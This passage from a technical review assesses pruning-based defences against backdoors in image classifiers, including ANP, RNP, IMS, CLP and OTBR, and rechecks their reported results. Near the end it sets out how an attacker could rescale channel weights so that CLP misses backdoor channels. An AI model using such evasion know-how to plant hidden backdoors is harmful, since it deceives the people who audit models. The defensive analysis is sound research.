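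For this reason ANP prunes at a fixed mask value and lets the share of pruned channels vary. In all four networks, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 combined high accuracy with low ASR. This rule did worse in later tests. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, list a threshold of 0.2 and a budget of 0.3 for CIFAR-10, both within the recommended ranges. On ResNet-50, ANP reduced average accuracy over six attacks from 92.20 to 33.81 percent. The BadNets network ended at 15.44 percent accuracy, barely above guessing, so its ASR of 4.40 percent is weak evidence that ANP removed the backdoor. *TARE* (2026), an audit of backdoor defences, reports that its version of ANP collapsed on two of eight installations under the fixed threshold, and relies mainly on a limit on lost accuracy instead.

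### What a low mask proves

As a control, Wu and Wang learned the masks without any perturbation by setting $\alpha$ to 1, which leaves only the clean loss. No mask came close to zero, and ASR stayed high throughout training. When they pruned channels in order of mask value, ASR became low once more than 5 percent were gone, as it did with ANP. But accuracy dropped significantly beyond 5 percent with these masks, while it stayed fairly high with ANP.

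Some of the information about where the backdoor lies therefore doesn't come from perturbation. A channel that only the trigger uses contributes little on clean images, and even a slightly smaller mask puts it among the first to be pruned. Perturbation separates harmful channels from useful ones more sharply, so pruning removes fewer useful channels. Wu and Wang call perturbation the key to telling the two apart, which is fair for accuracy but overstates its role in lowering ASR.

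Wu and Wang conjecture that some sensitive channels have nothing to do with the backdoor. They base this on runs of different lengths. To lower the attack success rate by the same amount, ANP had to remove about 1 percent more of the network after 2,000 rounds than after shorter runs. On ResNet-18, that is about 48 more channels, whose masks they think fall late in training. They did not test the channels individually, which would show how many of the 233 removed from the Blend network were backdoor channels in the strict sense.

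TAC offers a more direct check. Iwahana and colleagues compared several pruning methods with TAC in the layer just before the classifier. They report that these methods, including ANP, often select channels that poorly match the ones the trigger changes most. But ANP prunes all layers, so it may still find the right channels in earlier ones.

A low ASR after pruning doesn't prove that every backdoor channel is gone. Song and colleagues summarise two lines of work, which found that some repaired networks quickly regain the backdoor and that in others it remains dormant until an attacker reactivates it. An attacker can also spread the backdoor over many channels instead of relying on a few prominent ones, as *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) demonstrates.

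### Later methods that learn a mask

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method, RNP, that keeps the mask but drops the perturbation budget. RNP first changes the weights to increase the network's error on clean images, until accuracy is close to guessing. It then freezes the damaged weights and trains one mask per filter to restore accuracy on the same images. Filters with low mask values are suspected of carrying the backdoor, and RNP removes them from the original network.

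The damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the target class, much as the perturbed networks did in Wu and Wang's experiment. Li and colleagues say the masks are low because recovery reuses backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features. The reason may be simpler. If the damaged network labels everything "plane", turning down the filters that favour "plane" is an easy way to reduce its error.

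In one BadNets network, RNP removed only 41 neurons and ASR fell from 100 to 0.20 percent. Against the same kind of attack, ANP needed to remove some 240 units, about 5 percent of a ResNet-18. If the two networks were similar, most of the channels that ANP removed did not need to be removed to disable the backdoor. Li and colleagues also report that RNP outperformed ANP against 9 of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, and that ANP failed against attacks that manipulate the training procedure or the weights directly.

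That ranking has not held up well. When Iwahana and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over six attacks was 62.65 percent after RNP and 49.34 percent after ANP. The order reversed on a road-sign dataset, where the rate was 14.45 percent after RNP and 59.39 percent after ANP.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, learn a mask together with its opposite. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep ordinary classification, and the inverse mask should do the reverse. Most channels probably serve both tasks, so each channel also has a selection value $s$ that can exempt it from both masks. For a channel with mask value $m$, the two masks are

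$$m' = \operatorname{sig}\big(k(m-0.5)\big) + s\,\operatorname{sig}\big(k(0.5-m)\big),$$

$$\bar{m}' = \operatorname{sig}\big(k(0.5-m)\big) + s\,\operatorname{sig}\big(k(m-0.5)\big).$$

The function $\operatorname{sig}$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $k = 20$ makes the rise steep. If $m$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0, the mask keeps the channel and the inverse removes it. If $m$ is 0.1 and $s$ is still 0, the mask removes the channel and the inverse keeps it. If $s$ is 1, both keep the channel whatever $m$ is.

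IMS starts training by finding channels that matter only for clean images. It then searches for changes to the images that alter the original network's prediction and produce the same wrong answer under the inverse mask, which removes the clean-task channels. These changes stand in for the unknown trigger. IMS then adjusts the masks so that the pruned network classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats the search. Unlike ANP, it perturbs the images rather than the weights.

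Dunnett and colleagues ran the methods on 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The table gives medians. Accuracy loss is relative to the accuracy before pruning.

| Method | ASR (%) with 2 / 10 / 100 images per class | Accuracy loss (%) with 2 / 10 / 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RNP | 71.1 / 80.6 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
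| Fine-Pruning | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 |
| IMS | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 |

ANP did far worse than in 2021, when it reduced ASR to less than 4 percent with 50 images per class. Its median accuracy loss of zero suggests that it often removed too little. Fine-Pruning had a lower median ASR in all three settings, although it also retrains the weights. IMS removed the most. Dunnett and colleagues call its extra accuracy loss marginal, which is hard to accept when the loss is 17.3 percent with two images per class.

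They also measured how often triggered images returned to their true class. With 100 images per class, the median accuracy on triggered images was about 43 percent of the original clean accuracy after ANP and 79 percent after IMS. So many of the ANP networks still gave a large share of triggered images a wrong label, whether the attacker's or another.

IMS made 1.7 to 13.0 percent of channels eligible for removal in the residual networks tested on CIFAR-10, and 0.2 to 2.8 percent in MobileNet. These percentages are upper limits because they include channels that only the inverse mask removes. The lower range for MobileNet is consistent with Wu and Wang's finding that a compact network has fewer dispensable channels.

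The reruns also show that ANP's results can vary widely between setups of the same attack. Iwahana and colleagues found that ANP lowered ASR on ResNet-18 to 2.67 percent for BadNets and 0.83 percent for the input-aware attack, close to the original results. Against Blend, however, ASR was still 91.12 percent after pruning, where Wu and Wang had reported 0.46 percent. Both groups blended in the trigger at a strength of 0.2, but Wu and Wang used random noise and Iwahana and colleagues used a Hello Kitty picture. Iwahana and colleagues also poisoned 10 percent of the images instead of 5, gave ANP 2,500 clean images instead of 500, and lowered the budget from 0.4 to 0.3. Because these settings all changed at once, it is unclear which change let the backdoor survive.

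## A sensitivity bound for each channel, computed from the weights alone

Zheng and colleagues find suspect channels from the network's weights alone, without the clean images that ANP needs. They calculate a Lipschitz bound on how fast each channel's output can change as the input image changes.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a channel bound

A function $g$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

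$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2 \;\leq\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2 .$$

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. For $g(x)=3x$ it is 3. For the ReLU it is 1, because the ReLU preserves the difference between two positive numbers and never increases any other difference.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias. Subtracting one output from another removes the bias, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on $W$. It equals the spectral norm,

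$$\lVert W\rVert_2 = \max_{z\neq 0}\frac{\lVert Wz\rVert_2}{\lVert z\rVert_2},$$

which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. If the layer has a single output, $W$ is one row of weights, and its spectral norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This quantity is the weight norm.

When one function feeds another, their constants multiply. If one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, the two together can enlarge it at most sixfold. Zheng and colleagues apply this rule to everything between the image and channel $k$ of layer $l$, which gives

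$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\leq\; \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert_2\,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2 .$$

The left side is the channel's Lipschitz constant. The right side is the bound, abbreviated UCLC. It is the product of the norm of the channel's own weights $w_k^{(l)}$ and the spectral norms of all the earlier layers. Each ReLU contributes a factor of 1.

### Why the earlier layers cancel

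All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so the product is the same for each. If the product is 1,000 and two channels have weight norms of 1 and 5, their bounds are 1,000 and 5,000, and the second is five times the first whatever the product is. CLP looks for channels whose bounds are unusually large for their layer, so it can skip the product and compare only the channels' weight norms.

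The formula assumes the layers form a simple chain, but ResNet-18 also has shortcuts. If a block's convolutions have a Lipschitz constant of $L$, the block with an identity shortcut has a constant of at most $1+L$. This changes the shared factor, but the factor is the same for every channel in a layer, so the bound can still be used to compare those channels.

Cancelling the product also discards information. Suppose the first layer doubles one input and leaves another unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. In the next layer, one channel has weights $(5, 0)$ and another has weights $(0, 5)$. Both have a bound of 10. The first channel's output can change ten times as fast as the image, but the second's can change only five times as fast. The bounds are equal because each is computed as if the channel's weights were applied to whatever the earlier layers amplify most.

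CLP's full bound is on each channel's sensitivity to the image, but its ranking of channels within a layer depends only on how strongly each one can respond to the previous layer's output. This weakens the case for describing CLP as a measure of sensitivity to the image.

### Convolutions and batch normalisation

A convolution is a linear layer, but its full matrix has far more entries than the layer has weights. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 32 by 32 feature maps, a convolution with 3 by 3 filters has 36,864 weights. Its matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries, most of them zero.

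To avoid building this matrix, Zheng and colleagues rearrange each channel's weights into a small matrix with one row per input channel and one column per filter position, which is 64 by 9 in this example. They use the small matrix's spectral norm in place of the exact value.

The two can differ. For a channel with one input and nine weights of 1, the small matrix is a single row of nine ones, whose spectral norm is 3. But on a uniform image, each output away from the edges is the sum of nine equal pixels, so the channel multiplies the image by 9. A filter with a central weight of 3 and zeros elsewhere also has a spectral norm of 3, and it multiplies the image by 3.

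For a 3 by 3 filter, the approximation never exceeds the exact norm and can be as low as a third of it. CLP's value is therefore not strictly an upper bound, even on the channel's response to the previous layer. The value only has to rank the channels well, and Zheng and colleagues call the results acceptable.

Batch normalisation is simpler to include. If $s_k$ is the channel's fixed standard deviation and $\gamma_k$ its learned scale, the combined linear layer has weights

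$$\hat{w}_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{s_k}\,w_k .$$

The subtracted mean and the added shift are constants, so they do not affect the bound.

The standard deviation can greatly affect a channel's combined weight norm. If two channels each have a filter norm of 1 and a scale of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, their combined weight norms are 1 and 5. CLP needs no images, but it uses $s_k$, which summarizes how the channel responded to the training images.

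This may help explain why a backdoor channel would have a high bound. If its filter responds weakly to ordinary images, and only a few percent of the training images carry the trigger, the channel's standard deviation may be small relative to the size of its filter. Strong responses to those few images would raise the standard deviation, which limits the effect. Zheng and colleagues do not separate the normalisation's contribution from the filter's.

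### How closely the bound follows the trigger's effect

The definition of a Lipschitz constant gives a direct link to TAC, the average change in a channel's output when the trigger appears. If $\delta(x)$ is the image with the trigger and $L_k$ is the channel's Lipschitz constant, then

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k \;\leq\; L_k \times \text{average of } \lVert x-\delta(x)\rVert_2 .$$

For a given trigger, a channel with a very large TAC must therefore have a large Lipschitz constant. The converse does not hold, because the constant depends on the worst-case input change, not on the trigger.

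This inequality is also too loose to be much use in a deep network once the bound replaces the constant. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that a BadNets trigger changes a CIFAR-10 image by 2.84 on average, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If 16 earlier layers each had a spectral norm of 2, the product of their norms would be 65,536, and the inequality would allow almost any TAC. Experiments would have to show whether the bound tracks TAC in practice.

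Zheng and colleagues tested this on one ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10. They made a scatter plot of the bound against TAC for each of the network's 20 convolutions, which together have 4,800 channels. They describe the correlation as strong and say that most channels with an extreme TAC also had an abnormally high bound. They give no correlation coefficient and no such plots for other attacks or a benign network.

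A benign network would have been a useful control, because some correlation between the bound and TAC should appear even without a backdoor, for almost any pattern stamped on the images. Doubling all of a channel's combined weights doubles both its bound and its response to any change in its input.

The outlying channels are better evidence, because this simple scaling does not explain why a few channels have such large values. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* plots TAC for 512 channels under several attacks and reports substantially higher values in backdoored networks than in benign ones. This supports part of the argument, but the finding concerns only TAC and does not show whether the bound identifies the same channels.

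The link may have varied between attacks even in the original study. Zheng and colleagues found that the clean-label attack needed a more carefully chosen pruning threshold than the others, and suggested that the bounds in the network with that backdoor were "not that high".

The broadest later test covers 76 backdoored ResNet-18 networks, with ten attacks and four datasets. For each network, Tajalli and colleagues took the largest bound in any layer and the largest TAC in the last convolutional layer. Across the networks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On CIFAR-10 with 5 percent poisoning, for example, the BadNets and WaNet networks had similar largest bounds (6.59 and 6.33), but their largest TAC values were 3.90 and 10.7.

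This is a weak result for the bound, but it does not refute the original claim. Zheng and colleagues compared channels within a layer, whereas this test compares whole networks, and the two maxima may come from different layers. Pooling datasets with different activation scales also lowers the correlation, as does noise. Both quantities typically varied by about 17 percent when Tajalli and colleagues retrained the same attack with a new random seed.

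In the same measurements, the largest bound in a clean CIFAR-10 network was 6.09, not far below the BadNets value, so ordinary channels can also have large bounds. Tajalli and colleagues conclude that a channel with a high bound does not necessarily respond to the trigger. They also describe the bound as a measure of "downstream influence", which is hard to reconcile with a formula that includes none of the layers after the channel.

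For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they propose dividing its TAC in the backdoored network by its TAC in a benign one, then multiplying the ratio by the bound. Dividing by the benign value removes the change that the trigger would cause in any network.

When four attacks were retrained with five seeds each, the average of this product ranked them in the same order every time. The ranking by largest bound changed so much between seeds that the average agreement was slightly below zero. Averaging over all the channels in the layer probably explains part of the product's stability. Like TAC, the product requires the trigger, and it also requires a clean network for comparison.

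### Changing the bound without changing the network

The bound depends on how a network's weights are scaled, and differently scaled weights can compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. An attacker can therefore multiply a channel's weights and bias by 0.1, then multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by 10. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the channel's weight norm falls to a tenth of what it was. With batch normalisation, the attacker would change the learned scale and shift instead.

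In ResNet-18, the attacker can do this separately for each of the 1,920 channels in the first convolutions of the blocks, because only the second convolution in the same block takes that channel as input. The outputs of the other convolutions are added to those of other layers, so the attacker would have to rescale several layers together. The enlarged weights can raise the bounds of channels in the next layer. But if most of those channels use the altered channel as input, their bounds may rise together, and none would necessarily stand out.

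Scaling a channel down reduces its TAC and its bound by the same factor, so this problem affects both measures, and neither is determined by the network's function alone.

Ordinary training limits the problem somewhat because weight decay, which most of these experiments use, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a channel in a network without batch normalisation has incoming weights of norm 4 and outgoing weights of norm 1. Its penalty is proportional to $4^2+1^2=17$. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged and reduces the sum to $2^2+2^2=8$.

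Weight decay favours channels whose incoming and outgoing weights are about the same size. If training approaches that balance, the size of the incoming weights also indicates how strongly later layers use the channel. This suggests why a measure that ignores the later layers might still find channels that affect the output, although batch normalisation complicates the argument.

### How much of the bound is simply weight size

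For a 3 by 3 filter, the small matrix has nine columns and therefore at most nine singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs in separate directions. Their squares add up to the square of the weight norm, and the largest is the spectral norm. The largest square must be at least a ninth of the total, so

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,\lVert w_k\rVert_2 \;\leq\; \lVert W_k\rVert_2 \;\leq\; \lVert w_k\rVert_2 .$$

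Here $W_k$ is the small matrix for channel $k$. If one channel's weight norm is more than three times another's, its spectral norm is larger too. ResNet-18 also has three shortcut convolutions with 1 by 1 filters. Their small matrices have only one column, so the spectral norm equals the weight norm for these 896 channels.

In the other layers, the arrangement of the weights can still matter. The spectral norm equals the full weight norm when a channel's 3 by 3 kernels are all multiples of one pattern. For a channel with 512 inputs and random, independent weights, it is only about 0.38 of the weight norm. A channel with an ordinary weight norm could therefore score more than twice as high as its neighbours because its kernels share one pattern. The original study does not compare the spectral norm with the plain weight norm on the same channels, which would separate this effect from that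 of weight size.

Other work suggests that the size of a channel's weights alone provides much of the information needed to identify backdoor channels. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) plots each channel's weight norm against its TAC for ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet-18. It reports that the two are highly correlated, though it too gives no coefficient, and attributes the correlation to large weights letting the trigger's features override those of the image.

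They also tried to shrink the large channels. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5 percent of the clean training data barely changed the weight norms of a network with a Blend backdoor, and the attack success rate fell only from 97.71 to 82.22 percent. Their method, FT-SAM, first perturbs the weights to raise the loss, allowing larger changes to larger weights. It then updates the network to lower the loss under that perturbation.

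FT-SAM reduced the norms, especially the largest ones. The attack success rate fell to 4.91 percent, and accuracy fell from 93.44 to 92.44 percent. This fits the view that large weights sustain the backdoor, but retraining also changes what the channels detect, so the smaller norms may not be why the attack success rate fell.

A channel may be large because it is useful, which makes size a weaker marker of backdoors. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, accounted for this by comparing filters that mattered equally for clean images. They removed filters one at a time from ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor and measured how much the loss rose on clean and triggered images. Most backdoor filters had larger weight norms than clean filters of equal importance to clean images. Some filters served both the clean task and the backdoor.

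A backdoor filter need not, then, be among the largest in its layer. It may only be larger than its contribution to clean accuracy would suggest, and a bound computed from the weights alone cannot detect that mismatch. Li and colleagues look for it by learning masks that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\mathbf{m}) + \lambda\sum_j m_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on clean images, $m_j$ is the mask of filter $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large filter costs more to keep, so its mask falls unless the filter helps to classify clean images. They say that this step alone is enough against BadNets and WaNet, with 1 percent of the clean data in their experiments.

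The full method adds a step that first weakens the clean-task filters to expose smaller backdoor filters, and another that protects filters important for clean accuracy. Pruning 30 filters from each CIFAR-10 network left an average ASR of 4.03 percent over ten attacks. Accuracy fell by an average of about 0.7 points based on the individual results, although the paper gives an average of 2.19.

The pattern's limits also apply to the bound. Li and colleagues found the pattern strong in heavily regularised networks but less obvious in those with less regularisation or incomplete training, as one would expect if weight decay links a filter's size to its use.

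They also suggest that two attacks, DFST and LIRA, may produce smaller backdoor filters. DFST uses a change in the image's style as its trigger, and LIRA trains a trigger generator together with the classifier. Both attacks still had an ASR of about 60 percent after CLP, which is consistent with that suggestion.

Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean and Compact*, looked for large weights across whole layers instead of in single channels. They split each layer's weights into components, each of which responds to one combination of inputs and feeds one combination of output channels. A component's singular value measures its strength. Without using any images, they scaled down the components whose singular values were far above the layer's average.

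In a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor, stronger scaling steadily reduced the last convolutional layer's activations on triggered images but barely changed them on clean ones. The table shows the effect of scaling on four CIFAR-10 networks before fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before (accuracy / ASR, %) | After scaling (accuracy / ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.13 / 97.96 | 92.01 / 14.29 |
| Blend | 93.45 / 99.67 | 88.58 / 10.83 |
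| Input-aware | 94.33 / 99.60 | 92.40 / 1.50 |
| WaNet | 93.71 / 99.32 | 88.14 / 3.04 |

These results support the idea that backdoors depend on unusually strong weights, but not the idea that this strength lies in individual channels. A component can involve every channel in a layer even if no channel has an unusual norm. A layer's largest singular value also approximates its spectral norm, one of the factors that cancel when CLP compares channels in later layers.

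BadNets kept the highest ASR after scaling. Phan and colleagues found that CLP reduced its ASR to 3.29 percent, which suggests that measuring channels separately helps against a small fixed patch. But CLP also reduced accuracy to 88.45 percent, compared with 92.01 percent for scaling, so some of its advantage may come from removing more of the network.

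## Pruning the channels with the largest bounds

CLP removes every channel whose bound is unusually large for its layer. Zheng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the average ASR from 98.72 to 2.81 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It took 2.87 seconds on a desktop CPU, while the methods they compared it with took 12 to 26 seconds on a graphics card.

### The rule

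For each convolution, CLP calculates the spectral norm $\sigma_k$ of every channel's small matrix, with batch normalisation included. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of these values across the layer, and removes channel $k$ if

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s.$$

The pruning threshold $u$ is the method's only setting. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. If a layer's bounds have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, CLP removes channels with bounds above 1.6 when $u$ is 3 and above 2 when $u$ is 5. CLP calculates all the cutoffs from the original network, so removing channels from one layer does not affect which channels it removes from the next.

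The rule is a common test for outliers in normally distributed data. If the values in every layer were normally distributed, a threshold of 3 would remove about 0.13 percent of channels, or six or seven of the 4,800 in ResNet-18's convolutions. A threshold of 5 would almost never remove any. CLP would then do little to a network without outliers, but spectral norms need not be normally distributed.

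### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on about 95 percent of each training set and poisoned 10 percent of the images. Besides the five attacks introduced earlier, they tested the Trojan attack, which optimises its trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network, and SSBA, which gives every image its own trigger. They ran SSBA only on Tiny ImageNet because it needs larger images. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent.

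| Attack | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after CLP | Tiny ImageNet before | Tiny ImageNet after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 93.86 / 100.00 | 93.46 / 1.38 | 62.99 / 99.89 | 62.94 / 0.61 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 / 93.89 | 93.69 / 1.06 | | |
| Trojan | 94.06 / 100.00 | 93.54 / 2.06 | 64.09 / 99.99 | 63.86 / 0.77 |
| Clean-label | 93.14 / 100.00 | 91.89 / 2.84 | 64.94 / 84.74 | 64.71 / 0.41 |
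| Blend | 94.17 / 99.62 | 94.07 / 1.90 | 63.30 / 99.70 | 63.12 / 0.74 |
| Input-aware | 93.87 / 97.91 | 92.78 / 9.88 | 61.40 / 98.28 | 59.09 / 8.70 |
| WaNet | 94.50 / 99.67 | 94.06 / 0.56 | 60.76 / 99.92 | 59.52 / 1.57 |
| SSBA | | | 66.51 / 99.78 | 63.49 / 0.42 |
| Average | 94.03 / 98.72 | 93.36 / 2.81 | 63.43 / 97.47 | 62.39 / 1.89 |

CLP did worst against the input-aware attack on both datasets. An ASR of 8.70 percent is high with 200 classes, since random guessing would choose the target class only 0.5 percent of the time, so part of that backdoor probably survived. CLP reduced accuracy most on the SSBA network, by 3.02 points. The tables don't report the spread between runs, so it is unclear how much retraining the networks would change these figures.

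Zheng and colleagues also ran ANP, with 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet, whereas CLP uses none. ANP left an average ASR of 18.23 percent on CIFAR-10 and 17.62 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Most of CLP's lead comes from one network on each dataset. ANP left an ASR of 86.22 percent for all-to-all BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 86.98 percent for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. Without those two networks, ANP averages 6.90 and 6.06 percent, against 3.10 and 1.94 percent for CLP.

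The comparison with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which retrains the network to imitate the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy, is less reliable. NAD and ANP have the same accuracy and the same ASR in three of the seven CIFAR-10 rows, in both the conference paper and the preprint. The ANP entries average 18.23 percent, as reported, but the NAD entries average 3.67 percent instead of the reported 4.30, so the mistake is probably in the NAD column. CLP's reported averages match its entries on both datasets.

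### How much the threshold matters

When Zheng and colleagues lowered $u$ from 10 to 0 on CIFAR-10 networks with five different backdoors, ASR fell to almost zero before accuracy fell much. They take this as evidence that backdoor channels usually have higher bounds than ordinary ones. The gap in $u$ between the two drops was wide for Blend, where any value from 3 to 5 worked, and narrowest for the clean-label attack.

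The order of the two drops is good evidence that the bound selects channels worth removing. However, removing channels might weaken the backdoor more than the rest of the network, whichever channels are chosen. Removing the same number at random would test this, but Zheng and colleagues do not report doing so.

For some attacks, ASR jumped back to 100 percent as $u$ approached 0. At $u = 0$, CLP removes only the channels whose bounds exceed their layer's mean, which is about half of them if the bounds are distributed symmetrically. Zheng and colleagues overstate this when they explain that nearly all the channels are gone by then and the predictions are meaningless. Removing half of every layer without retraining could still ruin the network. If the ruined network assigns every image to the target class, its ASR is 100 percent whether or not the backdoor remains.

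Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, point out that any threshold is difficult to choose. In the original scatter plots of the bound against TAC, most channels react to the trigger at least slightly, and the channels do not form two distinct clusters. They conclude that pruning may not be the best strategy. *MARS* (2025), which proposes a defence for networks that several parties train together, similarly criticises CLP for losing accuracy if it prunes too much and leaving a high ASR if it prunes too little. The Blend result suggests that the range of thresholds that avoids both problems can be wide, but its width depends on the attack.

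The best threshold also depends on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in ResNet, VGG and SENet networks, using two depths of each. SENet learns to reweight its channels for each image. A wider range of thresholds worked on VGG and SENet than on ResNet. The best value for VGG-16, about 9, did not work on the other networks, but values between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well on all six. Later researchers have used much lower values in other settings. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) sets $u$ to 1 when it applies CLP to the adapter module of a model that processes both images and text.

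### Fewer poisoned images

Zheng and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned training images while keeping $u$ at 3. Their table appears to have the labels for 1 and 10 percent the wrong way round. The row marked 1 percent repeats most of the main results, which they obtained with 10 percent poisoning. Their text also says that the clean-label attack did best against CLP at 1 percent, with an ASR of about 10 percent, but that figure is in the row marked 10 percent. With the two labels exchanged, ASR after pruning was as follows:

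| Images poisoned | BadNets, all-to-one | BadNets, all-to-all | Trojan | Clean-label | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 2.84 | 1.90 |
| 5% | 6.42 | 0.76 | 5.56 | 5.96 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.76 | 0.74 | 3.32 | 10.04 | 0.83 |

Only the clean-label attack became steadily harder to remove as the share of poisoned images fell. At 5 percent poisoning, CLP also lowered the accuracy of the network with this backdoor by 3.75 points, three times the drop at 10 percent. Zheng and colleagues say that an ASR of about 10 percent poses no considerable threat, but whether it does depends on the use. An attacker who can try several images would need only about ten attempts on average to succeed.

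### A ceiling on the number of channels removed

The rule limits how many channels CLP can remove in any network. A large outlier raises the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in its layer, and so raises the threshold it has to exceed. If a layer has too many outliers, none of them exceeds the threshold.

Suppose CLP flags a share $p$ of a layer's channels, and that these channels exceed the layer's mean by $a$ on average. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other channels must lie below it by $pa/(1-p)$ on average. The variance $s^2$ is therefore at least

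$$p\,a^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{pa}{1-p}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,a^2 .$$

Every flagged channel exceeds the mean by more than $u\,s$, so $a$ is also greater than $u\,s$. Substituting this and dividing by $s^2$ gives

$$1 > \frac{p}{1-p}\,u^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p < \frac{1}{1+u^2}.$$

A form of Cantelli's inequality limits CLP to flagging less than 10 percent of the channels in any layer at $u = 3$ and less than 3.8 percent at $u = 5$.

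Take a layer of 64 channels in which ordinary channels have a norm of 1 and outlying channels have a norm of 2. At $u = 3$, one extra outlier changes the result completely:

| Outlying channels | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.094 | 0.291 | 1.968 | All 6 |
| 7 | 1.109 | 0.312 | 2.046 | None |

CLP would still miss all seven channels if their norms were larger. At a norm of 100 each, for example, the threshold would rise to about 104.5.

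Variation among the ordinary channels lowers the limit further. If their norms have a standard deviation of 0.15, CLP catches outliers with a norm of 2 when there are five of them, but misses them when there are six. A rule based on the median and the typical distance from it would avoid this limit, because a minority of outliers barely moves the median, however large they are.

An attacker who knew the rule could exploit the ceiling by rescaling channels, which changes their norms but not the network's outputs. In the 64-channel example, a single backdoor channel with a norm of 2 would stand out. If the attacker enlarged six harmless channels to the same norm, CLP would remove none of the seven.

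ResNet-18 has five convolutions at each of four widths: 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. At $u = 3$, CLP can remove at most 6, 12, 25 and 51 channels from a layer of each width, or 470 of 4,800 in total. At $u = 5$ the maximum is 170, fewer than the 233 units that ANP removed from Wu and Wang's Blend network. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in 13 convolutions in its standard layout, and CLP can remove at most 47 of them at $u = 9$. It can remove none from the two 64-channel layers, because no value among 64 can be nine standard deviations above their mean.

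It is unclear how close CLP comes to these limits. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many channels it removed from any network. *defense.clp*, the CLP module in the widely used benchmark BackdoorBench, can test a range of thresholds, but its documentation lists only accuracy and ASR measures among the results. At $u = 3$, the number of channels removed from ResNet-18 could be anywhere from a few to 470.

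CLP assumes that few channels in each layer have high bounds, so it would flag only a small share of the channels in any network, backdoored or not. That small share is therefore not evidence that backdoor channels are few. The fall in ASR does show that removing less than a tenth of each layer was enough to disable most of these backdoors. But other channels that took part in the backdoor could remain, and CLP provides no way to count them.

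Methods that can remove any number of channels provide better evidence that a backdoor can depend on few of them. Using one such method, RNP, Li and colleagues disabled a BadNets backdoor by removing about 1 percent of a ResNet-18.

Some backdoors may not meet CLP's assumption. On networks adapted from pre-trained ones, *Secure Transfer Learning* tried thresholds from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and found none that combined low ASR with high accuracy. The paper suggests these backdoors rely on channels that are "more dispersed".

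### Finding suspects by unlearning noise

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, propose another method that needs no real images, called OTBR. It generates images of random noise, gives them random labels, and changes the network's weights to increase its error on them. After 20 batches, it measures how far each channel's weights have moved:

$$\mathrm{NWC}_j = \lVert \theta_j^{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_j\rVert_1 .$$

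Here $\theta_j$ contains the original weights of channel $j$, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes. OTBR then returns to the original network and prunes the 5 percent of channels with the largest changes. As with CLP, the number of channels to remove is roughly set in advance, so it does not indicate how many the backdoor uses.

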